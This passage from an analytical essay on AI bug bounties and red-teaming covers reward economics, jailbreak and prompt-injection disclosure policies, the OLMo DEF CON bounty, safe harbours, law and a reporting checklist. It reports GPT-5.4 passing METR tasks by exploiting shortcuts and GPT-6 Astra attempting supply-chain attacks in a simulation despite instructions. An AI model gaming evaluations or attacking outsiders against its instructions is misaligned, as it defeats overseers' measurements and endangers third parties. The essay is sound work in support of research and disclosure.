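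Maillart and colleagues also compare flaws to genes, which may have no visible effect until the environment changes. Similarly, a flaw can go undetected through years of testing by one group and appear quickly when someone uses the software differently. This is a good argument for bringing in new people instead of paying the same ones to continue. The comparison also fits the rise in unique findings when private programmes on Bugcrowd opened to the public.

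### The reward as a price

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a different way to read a null result. If nobody claims a company's reward for breaking its system, breaking the system probably costs more than the reward, since otherwise somebody could have profited. He suggested raising the reward until someone claims it, so that the final amount would indicate the cost of finding a flaw. This has an advantage over counting hours, because a criminal or a rival company would also have to spend money.

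The argument must account for the risk of not getting paid. Let R be the reward, C the cost of finding the flaw and q the chance that a researcher who spends C will be paid. A researcher motivated by money will try only if q × R exceeds C. An unclaimed reward is therefore evidence that C exceeds q × R, which may be much less than R. OpenAI's GPT-5 biology bounty offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak. A participant who expected nine equally capable rivals to succeed too would have had a 10 per cent chance of being first, so the work would have been worth doing for the money only if it cost less than $2,500.

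The public also has to know whether anyone claimed the reward. OpenAI has not published this for its biology bounties, so outsiders cannot use the $25,000 reward as evidence. The company may still learn from a bounty whose outcome it keeps confidential.

Other buyers weaken the argument too. Someone who already has a working attack will report it only if the reward is better than the alternatives, which include selling it or using it. If nobody had won Vercel's top reward of $50,000, it might have been because Vercel Sandbox was hard to break, or because people with good attacks preferred to sell them elsewhere or use them.

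Finally, the people most able to find a flaw may not take part. At Google, higher rewards drew experienced researchers to harder targets, and OpenAI's totals fit this pattern. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reported 209 rewarded submissions by March 2025, when OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. A year later, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported 409 rewarded vulnerabilities since April 2023. The monthly average rose from about nine before the increase to about 17 after it. The higher reward may have contributed, but OpenAI also released many new products that year and researchers had better AI tools, so the rise is not evidence that OpenAI's security got worse.

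### OpenAI's new rewards

A serious flaw can earn far less than a bounty program's advertised maximum. On 18 October 2026, researchers at the security company Parameter told OpenAI about a way to read a ChatGPT user's private conversations. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), the victim only had to open a shared link, and the attacker could then also act through the victim's account. OpenAI blocked the attack by 26 October and paid $5,000, when its maximum reward was $100,000. Simon Willison thought the payment might be low for a flaw of this kind. The unclaimed maximum was therefore a poor estimate of what researchers would accept for a way to read strangers' chats.

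OpenAI raised its rewards on 2 November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000. The basic maximum for exceptional flaws is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

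Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how OpenAI reaches that figure. OpenAI multiplies $100,000 by 1.30 because the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, then applies the bonus for a researcher at the top level of its loyalty scheme. The total of $171,925 implies that the last bonus is another 15 per cent (100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 171,925). OpenAI gives the sum as an illustration, and Clubic notes that the company has not paid it to anyone.

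Clubic also gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The payment for it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is a basic reward of $30,000 with the same three bonuses applied. A newcomer who found the same flaw in an older feature would get at most $34,500, even with an excellent report. The newcomer's reward is the better figure for the price argument, because an attacker gets no loyalty bonus and might prefer an old feature.

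OpenAI will also top up rewards it paid in the 30 days before the announcement if the new ranges would have paid more. Parameter's award appears to fall within that period, so the top-up may better reflect how OpenAI now values the flaw than the original $5,000.

OpenAI may have raised its rewards to catch up with competitors, since according to Punto Informatico they had been rather low by comparison. The increase therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT has become harder to break. The new amounts make future null results more informative, because more people will find it worthwhile to look. But they apply to technical security flaws, so an unclaimed reward for account takeovers is not evidence of how hard a jailbreak is.

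### Effort when AI does the searching

Hours of work made sense as a measure of effort when people typed their own attacks. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours in the 2024 bounty by dividing the usage logs into fixed intervals and counting a participant as active in every interval in which they sent at least one query. Some participants used other language models to develop their attacks, so the researchers checked whether automated queries had distorted the estimate by leaving out those that arrived at more than one and a half times the fastest manual rate. The estimate changed by less than 150 hours, so automation probably had little effect on it.

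The method would work badly now that a participant can leave AI agents running. An agent that sends a query every few minutes overnight would add about eight hours to the total. Fifty agents working in parallel through the same account would add the same eight hours, despite doing 50 times as much work. If the agents worked on a private copy of the software, as researchers could with the open-source parts of Vercel Sandbox, the organiser's logs would show almost none of their work.

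Computing time can't be converted directly into human time, so the 700,000 chip-hours OpenAI spent searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 can't be compared with the 3,000 hours that people spent on Anthropic's bounty. The result of an automated search also depends on which model did the searching and how well its instructions suited the task. Money is a better common unit because it can cover both wages and computing, but the price of a given amount of AI work changes quickly. Someone seeking a $50,000 reward would lose money on an attack that costs $80,000 to find. If, a year later, better models cut that cost to $20,000, somebody may claim the reward even though the company has not changed its product.

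Working time is also a poor measure of how hard a flaw is to find unaided if the searcher had hints, because knowing that a flaw exists, and roughly where, removes most of the search. Adel Ka had such hints when he rediscovered PwnEscape with an AI assistant, by his account in under two hours. His time is good evidence of how quickly others could find the flaw after a partial disclosure.

AI also makes searchers more alike. If 200 participants ask the same model for ideas, many will get similar suggestions and miss the same flaws. The bound for 200 independent tries would then be too low. A capture-recapture estimate would also be too low, because the shared model makes the participants' findings overlap more. A participant with unusual methods may add more to a test than another hundred people who use the same model.

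### Reports that nobody can reproduce

AI has made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. According to Clubic, curl, an open-source project for transferring data over networks, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a growing number of unreliable reports, many written with AI.

A flood of AI-assisted reports can lower the number of confirmed findings even as the number of real flaws reported rises. Suppose a project used to receive 100 reports a month, 20 of them valid, and reviewed them all. With AI tools in use, it receives 500, of which 25 are valid. If the staff can review only 200, chosen at random, they will confirm about ten, and the published count will halve. An outsider who doesn't know how many reports went unread might conclude that the software had improved.

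Asking for proof moves some of the work back to the person reporting the flaw. OpenAI adds a 15 per cent bonus for reports with a demonstration that its engineers can reproduce. It says a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it and what damage would result. Clubic notes that OpenAI does not present the bonus as a response to bad AI reports. Even so, the bonus should discourage them. It is less strict than Vercel's rule, which excluded any flaw without a live demonstration. Someone who has found a real weakness but can't build a polished attack still has a reason to report it to OpenAI.

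Requiring proof that an attack works makes a count of findings more reliable. A null result remains as uncertain as before, because flaws that nobody had time to exploit go unreported or unpaid. AI may reduce that problem as it gets better at building working attacks, but it will also make such proof a weaker sign of human skill or effort.

OpenAI now uses its own models to search for flaws before outsiders can report them. Its *The defender's window is closing* describes a continuous process, called the Defense Factory, in which the company maps its systems, looks for vulnerabilities, reproduces them and verifies the repairs. If this works, outsiders will find fewer flaws, but the count of findings could also fall because researchers lose interest or reviewers fall behind. OpenAI could partly separate these explanations by checking how many valid bounty reports describe flaws that the Defense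 Factory had already found. If it had found 30 of the next 40, it would be catching about three-quarters of what outsiders can find, although its share of all flaws would be lower if OpenAI and the outsiders were relying on the same models.

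## Who may report a flaw, and who may publish it

A count of findings leaves out flaws that researchers had no way to report or that a company refused to consider. Even a confirmed finding may never become public.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a writing assistant to explain how to make a poison. A small company sells the assistant, which runs on a large developer's model, and the prompt also works on two rival models. The researcher may find that the company has no address for reports, or that its policy excludes jailbreaks. Even if the company accepts them, someone else may have already reported this one, and the researcher may never learn what happened to the earlier report.

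Suppose the report is new and the company confirms it. The researcher may have signed a confidentiality agreement to take part, as participants in OpenAI's biology bounties must. The company may be unable to fix the flaw because the weakness is in a model it doesn't control. If the researcher has agreed to publish only after a fix, they could wait indefinitely. Even if the model's developer eventually fixes it, the two rivals may never hear about the prompt.

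With ordinary software flaws, outsiders can measure part of the delay between discovery and publication. A company that accepts a report reserves an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and publishes the entry later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) defines the "disclosure gap" as the number of days between reservation and publication. The full delay is longer, because somebody had found the flaw before the company reserved the entry. OpenAI doesn't create catalogue entries for jailbreaks, so outsiders have no such record of how long it has known about one.

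### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists and searched bounty platforms, company websites and the files in which websites list their security contacts. At 96 companies, or 36 per cent, they found no way to report a flaw. Another 40 per cent paid bounties, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than a contact address.

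Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies put each kind of flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model's parameters or design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
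| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Eight of the eleven policies that mention jailbreaks (73 per cent) exclude them. Most of the other 253 vendors have no published position on jailbreaks, so this figure can't be generalised to all AI vendors.

A vendor with no published position on AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Piao and colleagues classify 115 vendors as "silent" because their policies do not address AI flaws. Cursor was one of them, yet it had already fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. A researcher who read only Cursor's policy could not have known that the company would accept such a report.

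The figures are also out of date for the largest developers. Piao and colleagues tracked policy changes until August 2025, before OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty. They could not see the rules of private programmes.

In the table, vendors usually accept a flaw when the policy describes it as damage to security, such as a leak of customers' data, and often reject one described as bad behaviour by the model. How a researcher words a report may therefore affect whether the vendor accepts it. For example, a report about a prompt that exposes another user's files is more likely to be accepted if it starts with the exposed files than if it starts with the word "jailbreak".

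Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably over-represents harms that the public can see. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who encounter these harms have no formal way to tell the vendor.

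### Vendors' reasons and the objections to them

Google's policy excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason is convincing when someone gets a chatbot to tell a rude joke, but much weaker when the answer helps someone make a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

OpenAI argued that flaws in a model's behaviour suit bounties poorly because engineers cannot fix each one directly. This is a reasonable objection to paying for every jailbreak, since a developer could pay for thousands without making the model much safer. But a developer that can't fix a flaw still needs reports of it to warn customers, restrict the product or watch for attacks. A company can also limit rewards to the most serious jailbreaks, as Anthropic's bounty does.

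Other vendors excluded flaws that had no measurable effect on security or that staff could not reproduce. Several considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Eight vendors, including OpenAI at the time, directed reports of AI problems to a separate form or email address but offered no reward for reports sent there. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track problems with harmful content, even if they don't treat them as security flaws.

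Vendors also have to limit the number of reports they receive. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a paper on how platforms discourage spam, cites Bugcrowd's new rules on poor AI-written reports and Cantina's deposits for bounty submissions. A deposit makes it expensive to send hundreds of careless reports, but it could also deter a student with one good report who can't afford to lose the money.

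Researchers complain that companies respond slowly or dispute how serious a flaw is. Piao and colleagues cite a team that found an attack on several companies' language systems using invisible characters. The team received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the flaw by the time the team published.

### The OLMo bounty

A vendor can reject almost any report as expected behaviour if it has never published what it expects. In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI tested a way around this problem at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, a two-day bounty on the institute's language model, OLMo. The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope set out in the model's documentation. They wrote a new model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, abilities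 and limits, and deliberately included claims that OLMo could not meet.

Participants had to show that the problem mattered, that it contradicted the documentation and that they had enough evidence. A single bad answer was usually not enough, because every language model fails sometimes. Suppose a developer acknowledges that its filter misses 5 per cent of harmful prompts. Someone who tries 20 harmful prompts would have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), even if the filter worked as described. To show a flaw, they would need to find a type of harmful prompt that the filter misses much more often.

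The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the attempts that had worked, and the panel judging the reports could check how often an attack failed.

The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Volunteers helped participants improve their reports and argue their case. The panel came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety. The panel included the vendor's staff, although *FLARE-AI* describes it as independent.

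The panel changed the rules during the event. It sent most reports back at the first stage, often because they contained a single example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, it began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could produce jailbreaks quickly, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for each one. One security engineer found both the early rejections and this change frustrating, but later won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid.

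The number of flaws is a poor measure of OLMo's safety, because the organisers had exaggerated what the model could do. The setup also made jailbreaks easier. The panel discovered during the event that WildGuard, the filter in front of OLMo, was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the system instructed OLMo to refuse rather than blocking the answer directly. Participants did not know this, and some of their jailbreaks might have failed against a stricter setup.

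One reported flaw led to a public correction. A policy researcher noticed that the broad claims in OLMo's model card seemed to cover legal advice. The model readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the public model card to exclude this use. Another document, which the participants had not seen, already excluded it.

The correction changed the documentation, but the model could still give bad legal advice. McGregor and colleagues believe the new wording makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That may be true of developers who build products with OLMo and read the model card, but the new wording does little to protect a person who asks one of those products about an eviction notice.

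McGregor and colleagues recommend that vendors document the whole system, including its filters, and save the larger rewards for systematic failures. They also suggest that vendors list the uses they support, because a list of banned uses grows only after someone finds a problem. They advise vendors that lack the expertise to judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This is sensible for medicine or law, but a vendor could put awkward flaws out of scope by prohibiting a use in its documentation without training the model to refuse it.

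### One report for several companies

Participants at DEF CON could walk over to the people judging their reports. Elsewhere, a researcher whose jailbreak works on several models may have to fill in a different form for each developer. *FLARE-AI* surveys 12 reporting systems and finds that only three allow anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 53. The survey also finds little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

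In 2025, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Piao and colleagues summarise it as standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Several of the same people then built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that standardises reports and passes them along the supply chain.

The tool's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so a "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine which questions follow.

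Only six of as many as 30 fields are compulsory, including the system affected, the type of flaw, a description and the likely effects. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and whether the reporter plans to publish. Developers want to know about plans to publish because a flaw that is about to become public is more urgent, but only two of the 12 existing systems included this question.

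The tool turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can just download the file, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. When a report names a model, the tool suggests sending the report to the model's developer and other organisations likely to need it. The researcher with the poison prompt could notify the model's developer and both rivals at once, without relying on any of them to tell the others. But no recipient would have to reply, fix the flaw or publish anything. Sending details of an unfixed flaw to more organisations also makes a leak more likely.

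There is still little evidence that the tool works. Between June and August 2025, its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and the designers changed the form in response to complaints. For example, they renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations", because filling in the field under its old name seemed like admitting wrongdoing. The designers have not yet measured whether people report more flaws with the tool or whether companies deal with them faster.

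### Safe harbours

A good reporting form doesn't help researchers who are afraid to report a flaw. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service at leading AI companies prohibited much of the work needed to find jailbreaks. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell how common suspensions were.

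Some researchers have asked AI companies to offer two kinds of safe harbour. A legal one would rule out lawsuits over the research and waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under a technical one, companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, let researchers appeal suspensions, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. The technical safe harbour matters because a company can stop a researcher's work by closing an account, without going to court.

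In return, researchers would stay within scope, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. After that they could publish if the law allowed it, whether or not the company had fixed the flaw. A participant who had signed a broader confidentiality agreement would not be free to do so.

Criminals might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide immediately whether to block a user who keeps asking about nerve agents. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or that an independent body could help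 review appeals. Advance approval would exclude some capable people without institutional connections, and an appeal might take so long that the company changes the model before the researcher regains access.

Companies also disagree with researchers about who should judge good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to make that judgment. Longpre and colleagues object that a company could then withdraw protection from someone whose findings embarrassed it. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of their proposal, but the researchers considered the new wording ambiguous.

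HackerOne published a standard safe harbour in 2023, and Longpre and colleagues based their proposal partly on it. By 2025, Piao and colleagues had found safe-harbour clauses in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18 per cent of the others. These clauses may not cover jailbreaks, since the ones Longpre and colleagues examined in 2024 mostly protected traditional security research. A company also cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, a particular risk for people who test whether image generators produce illegal pictures.

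### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can instead show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

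Companies that sign this chapter must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exemptions for companies that can show either that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code or that they were unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The requirement therefore concerns evaluators the company appoints, and does not by itself give an uninvited researcher permission to test a model or publish a jailbreak.

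California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies more on publication. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how third parties were involved. On that reading, a developer that used no outside testers could presumably comply by saying so. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* suggests a stricter duty, listing independent assessments among the required parts of a developer's safety framework. On either account, the developer seems to have considerable freedom to choose the testers and what they test.

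Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as a duty of large developers only. However, the official summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53* refers to frontier developers in general when it describes incident reports, and uses the word "large" only for other duties.

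Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office, which may give a researcher another place to report a flaw if the developer ignores them. But a jailbreak that a bounty participant found before anyone misused it would probably not count as an incident. The law also provides for reports from developers' employees, though bounty participants are unlikely to be employees.

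The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027. The public may therefore learn that a serious incident happened without learning which company's model was involved.

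## What a report must state for a reader to judge it

There seems to be no reporting standard for AI bug bounties. The closest standards cover penetration tests, benchmarks, evaluations by outsiders and company audits. Together they support nearly every item a reader needs to judge a bounty result. The main exception is information about duplicate and rejected reports.

### Existing standards and their status

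The oldest is NIST's 2008 guide to security testing by Scarfone and colleagues, which still appears to be current. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, but others may use it voluntarily. Scarfone and colleagues recommend finding the root cause of each weakness, because weaknesses can come from bad procedures as well as technical faults. An example of a bad procedure is the decision by OpenAI's staff in June 2026 to let ExploitGym continue after a warning.

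*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Version 1, from August 2025, appears to be the latest. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to suit red-teaming too, but warn that the standard is not sufficient for it.

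AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and constraints on publication. The Forum recommends its standards as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Forum also outlined conditions in 2026 for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's.

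In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues also proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At level 1, auditors typically spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they spend months, read internal documents and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

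OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what evaluators should report, although it is a developer's advice to the people who test its products. *PREP-Eval v1.0* is a protocol for recording the plan of an evaluation before it starts. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers what to publish and what to hold back. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dated July 2026. It covers tests scored without direct human judgement, so it is less useful for bounties, where staff review each report.

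### The checklist

| Item | What the report should include | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Exact version, settings and active protections | McCaslin and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Scope | What testers could and could not attack, with reasons for the exclusions | Brundage and colleagues; NIST |
| Threat model | The type of attacker, the route and the help they would need from the AI | McCaslin and colleagues |
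| Access | What testers could see and use, and what the company refused them | AEF-1; Brundage and colleagues |
| Effort | Participants, hours, money, computing and AI tools | AEF-1; OpenAI |
| Success rule | What counted as a break, and whether the organiser decided this beforehand | McCaslin and colleagues; *PREP-Eval v1.0* |
| Attempts | Failures as well as successes, with the uncertainty | McCaslin and colleagues; OpenAI |
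| Duplicates and rejections | The number of each, and the reasons for rejection | OpenAI, for rejections only |
| Severity | What an attacker would gain, at what cost and under which assumptions | OpenAI, for the attacker's costs |
| Fix and retest | What the company repaired, when, and who checked | Scarfone and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues |
| Control | Who paid, who judged the results and who could block publication | AEF-1; Brundage and colleagues |
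| Withheld material | What is missing, why, and whether it affects the conclusions | Charnock and colleagues; Canadian AI Safety Institute |

To identify the system tested, a report has to name the model and state which safeguards were on. OpenAI also wants evaluators to describe the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and further tries. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. If a report left out the limit, readers could mistake the lower score for the most the model can do.

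Severity depends partly on how cheaply an attacker can try again, so OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. An attack that costs $10 a try and works 2 per cent of the time costs $500 per success on average, which many attackers could afford. Yet if the attack hijacked someone else's AI agent, it would fall far short of the 50 per cent success rate that OpenAI's own Safety Bug Bounty requires for such attacks.

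Organisers sometimes have good reasons to change the success rule during a test. The panel at the OLMo bounty did so to keep participants interested. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators register their plan in advance and justify any departures from it. A dated list of rule changes would serve the same purpose for a bounty, because readers could see whether each change came before or after an awkward result.

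METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows why rejected results matter. The test estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. Readers who think METR was too strict or too lenient can compare the two figures. A bounty organiser could similarly publish how many reports it rejected for each reason, including duplicates, which help outsiders estimate how many flaws remain.

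A report's statement of who paid should include any free services the evaluator received. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider could withdraw them. An evaluator who depends on credits may hesitate to publish findings that could lead the provider to withdraw them.

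A report should also state what each participant did. Adan and colleagues examined a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several national institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing. Saying only that Kenya "took part" would be true, but it could suggest that Kenya had independently checked the results.

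### How the six cases compare

McCaslin and colleagues grade each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the same standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025. The table below uses a similar scale for one test or investigation from each of the six cases. It is more lenient than STREAM, which gives credit only for information in a single document. "Not found" means the public accounts do not appear to include the item, although the organiser may have published it somewhere less prominent.

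| Item | Anthropic bounty, 2024 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 biology bounty | Vercel challenge | Pwn2Own Berlin, coding agents | Hugging Face investigation | AISI's Astra simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stated |
| Scope | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Threat model | Partly | Partly | Stated | Stated | Not found | Stated |
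| Access | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stated | Stated |
| Effort | Stated | Not found | Not found | Partly | Stated | Stated |
| Success rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly |
| Attempts | Stated | Not found | Not found | Partly | Stated | Stated |
| Duplicates and rejections | Partly | Not found | Not found | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Severity | Stated | Not found | Partly | Not found | Partly | Stated |
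| Fix and retest | Partly | Not found | Partly | Not found | Partly | Not found |
| Control | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly |
| Withheld material | Partly | Partly | Not found | Not found | Stated | Not found |

The checklist fits the last two columns loosely. Investigations and simulations receive no bounty reports, so in those columns the row on duplicates and rejections covers overlapping or discarded data. The investigation's success rule comes from ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI's agents were taking.

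All six organisers stated their scope, but none fully reported the fixes and retests. A bounty organiser has to publish the scope so that participants know what to attack, but it can stop publishing once the test is over. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a missing count of attempts can make a result impossible to interpret, while a missing count of duplicates usually matters less.

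One of the largest contrasts is that Anthropic published bounty figures for effort, reports and near misses, while OpenAI published none for GPT-5.5, although the subject was equally sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure for embedded assessments: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. OpenAI's biology bounty has reached only the second level. OpenAI scores better than Anthropic on control because its confidentiality terms make clear that participants cannot publish their findings. Those terms don't explain why OpenAI itself has not released a summary or detailed report.

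The Vercel challenge and the Hugging Face investigation differ just as much in what they disclosed. METR and Redwood's investigators worked under tight restrictions in the Hugging Face investigation but described them in their report. Vercel was testing a commercial product built largely on public code, yet by the end of October 2026 it had apparently published neither its totals nor a reason for withholding them.

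### Two headlines with the conditions restored

Help Net Security's alarming headline was that GPT-6 Astra had run supply-chain attacks "despite being told not to". A single sentence with the missing conditions would read:

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 29 per cent of about 500 runs of simulations that AISI designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and there was no human supervisor. When the model's instructions explicitly ruled out other targets, it tried this in 4 of 49 runs of the ten most provocative scenarios.

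The reassuring headline from Anthropic's 2024 bounty was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. A fuller version would be:

In 2024, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype filter that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic counted no universal jailbreak among their 113 reports, although nine reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, and another appeared to succeed because of a fault in the surrounding software.

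No editor would print either as a headline, but a short headline can still include the most important condition. For Astra, that is the simulation, because it means no real person was attacked. "GPT-6 Astra attempts supply-chain attacks in UK simulation with safeguards off" is about as long as the original. For Anthropic, it is the refusal rate, as in "No universal jailbreak found in filter too strict for everyday use". The rest can go in the first paragraph, where readers will see it before they share the story.

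### Detail that could help attackers

Working prompts, dangerous answers and the steps for exploiting an unfixed flaw have to stay secret. Test questions often do too, partly because they could guide an attacker. AISI, summarising the Canadian institute's advice, notes that publishing them can also contaminate later tests. A future model may learn the answers in training and score well without the skill the test was meant to measure.

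An organiser can publish most of the checklist without revealing how any attack works. This includes the numbers of participants, hours, attempts, duplicates and rejections, and who controlled publication. The organiser can also describe the threat model and severity in outline. The number of questions and the pass mark are usually safe to publish even when the questions are not. If a flaw is still open, the organiser can publish the dates once it is fixed.

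Exclusions are harder to report because a list of untested systems could show an attacker where to look. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may often have to keep details of the scope private, but they want the public to know who carried out the audit, when, why and how. This problem hardly arises for most bounties, because the organiser has already published the scope to attract participants. It matters more for a private test of a system such as OpenAI's package server.

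An independent verifier can check the parts of a report that must stay secret. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit hazardous details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. For example, OpenAI could give AISI the five questions from its GPT-5.5 bounty and every entry. AISI could check whether the questions covered help that an attacker would need, whether OpenAI had graded the entries consistently, and whether any successful prompts still worked. OpenAI could then publish the totals with AISI's statement, without releasing the prompts.

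The verifier's statement has to be specific, because "We reviewed the results" could mean that someone read a two-page summary. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. The developer would have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information and could not remove findings that were merely embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration when the two sides disagree about a redaction. The institutes themselves have not settled how much to share, and AISI lists this as an open question.

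### Whether full reports would discourage testing

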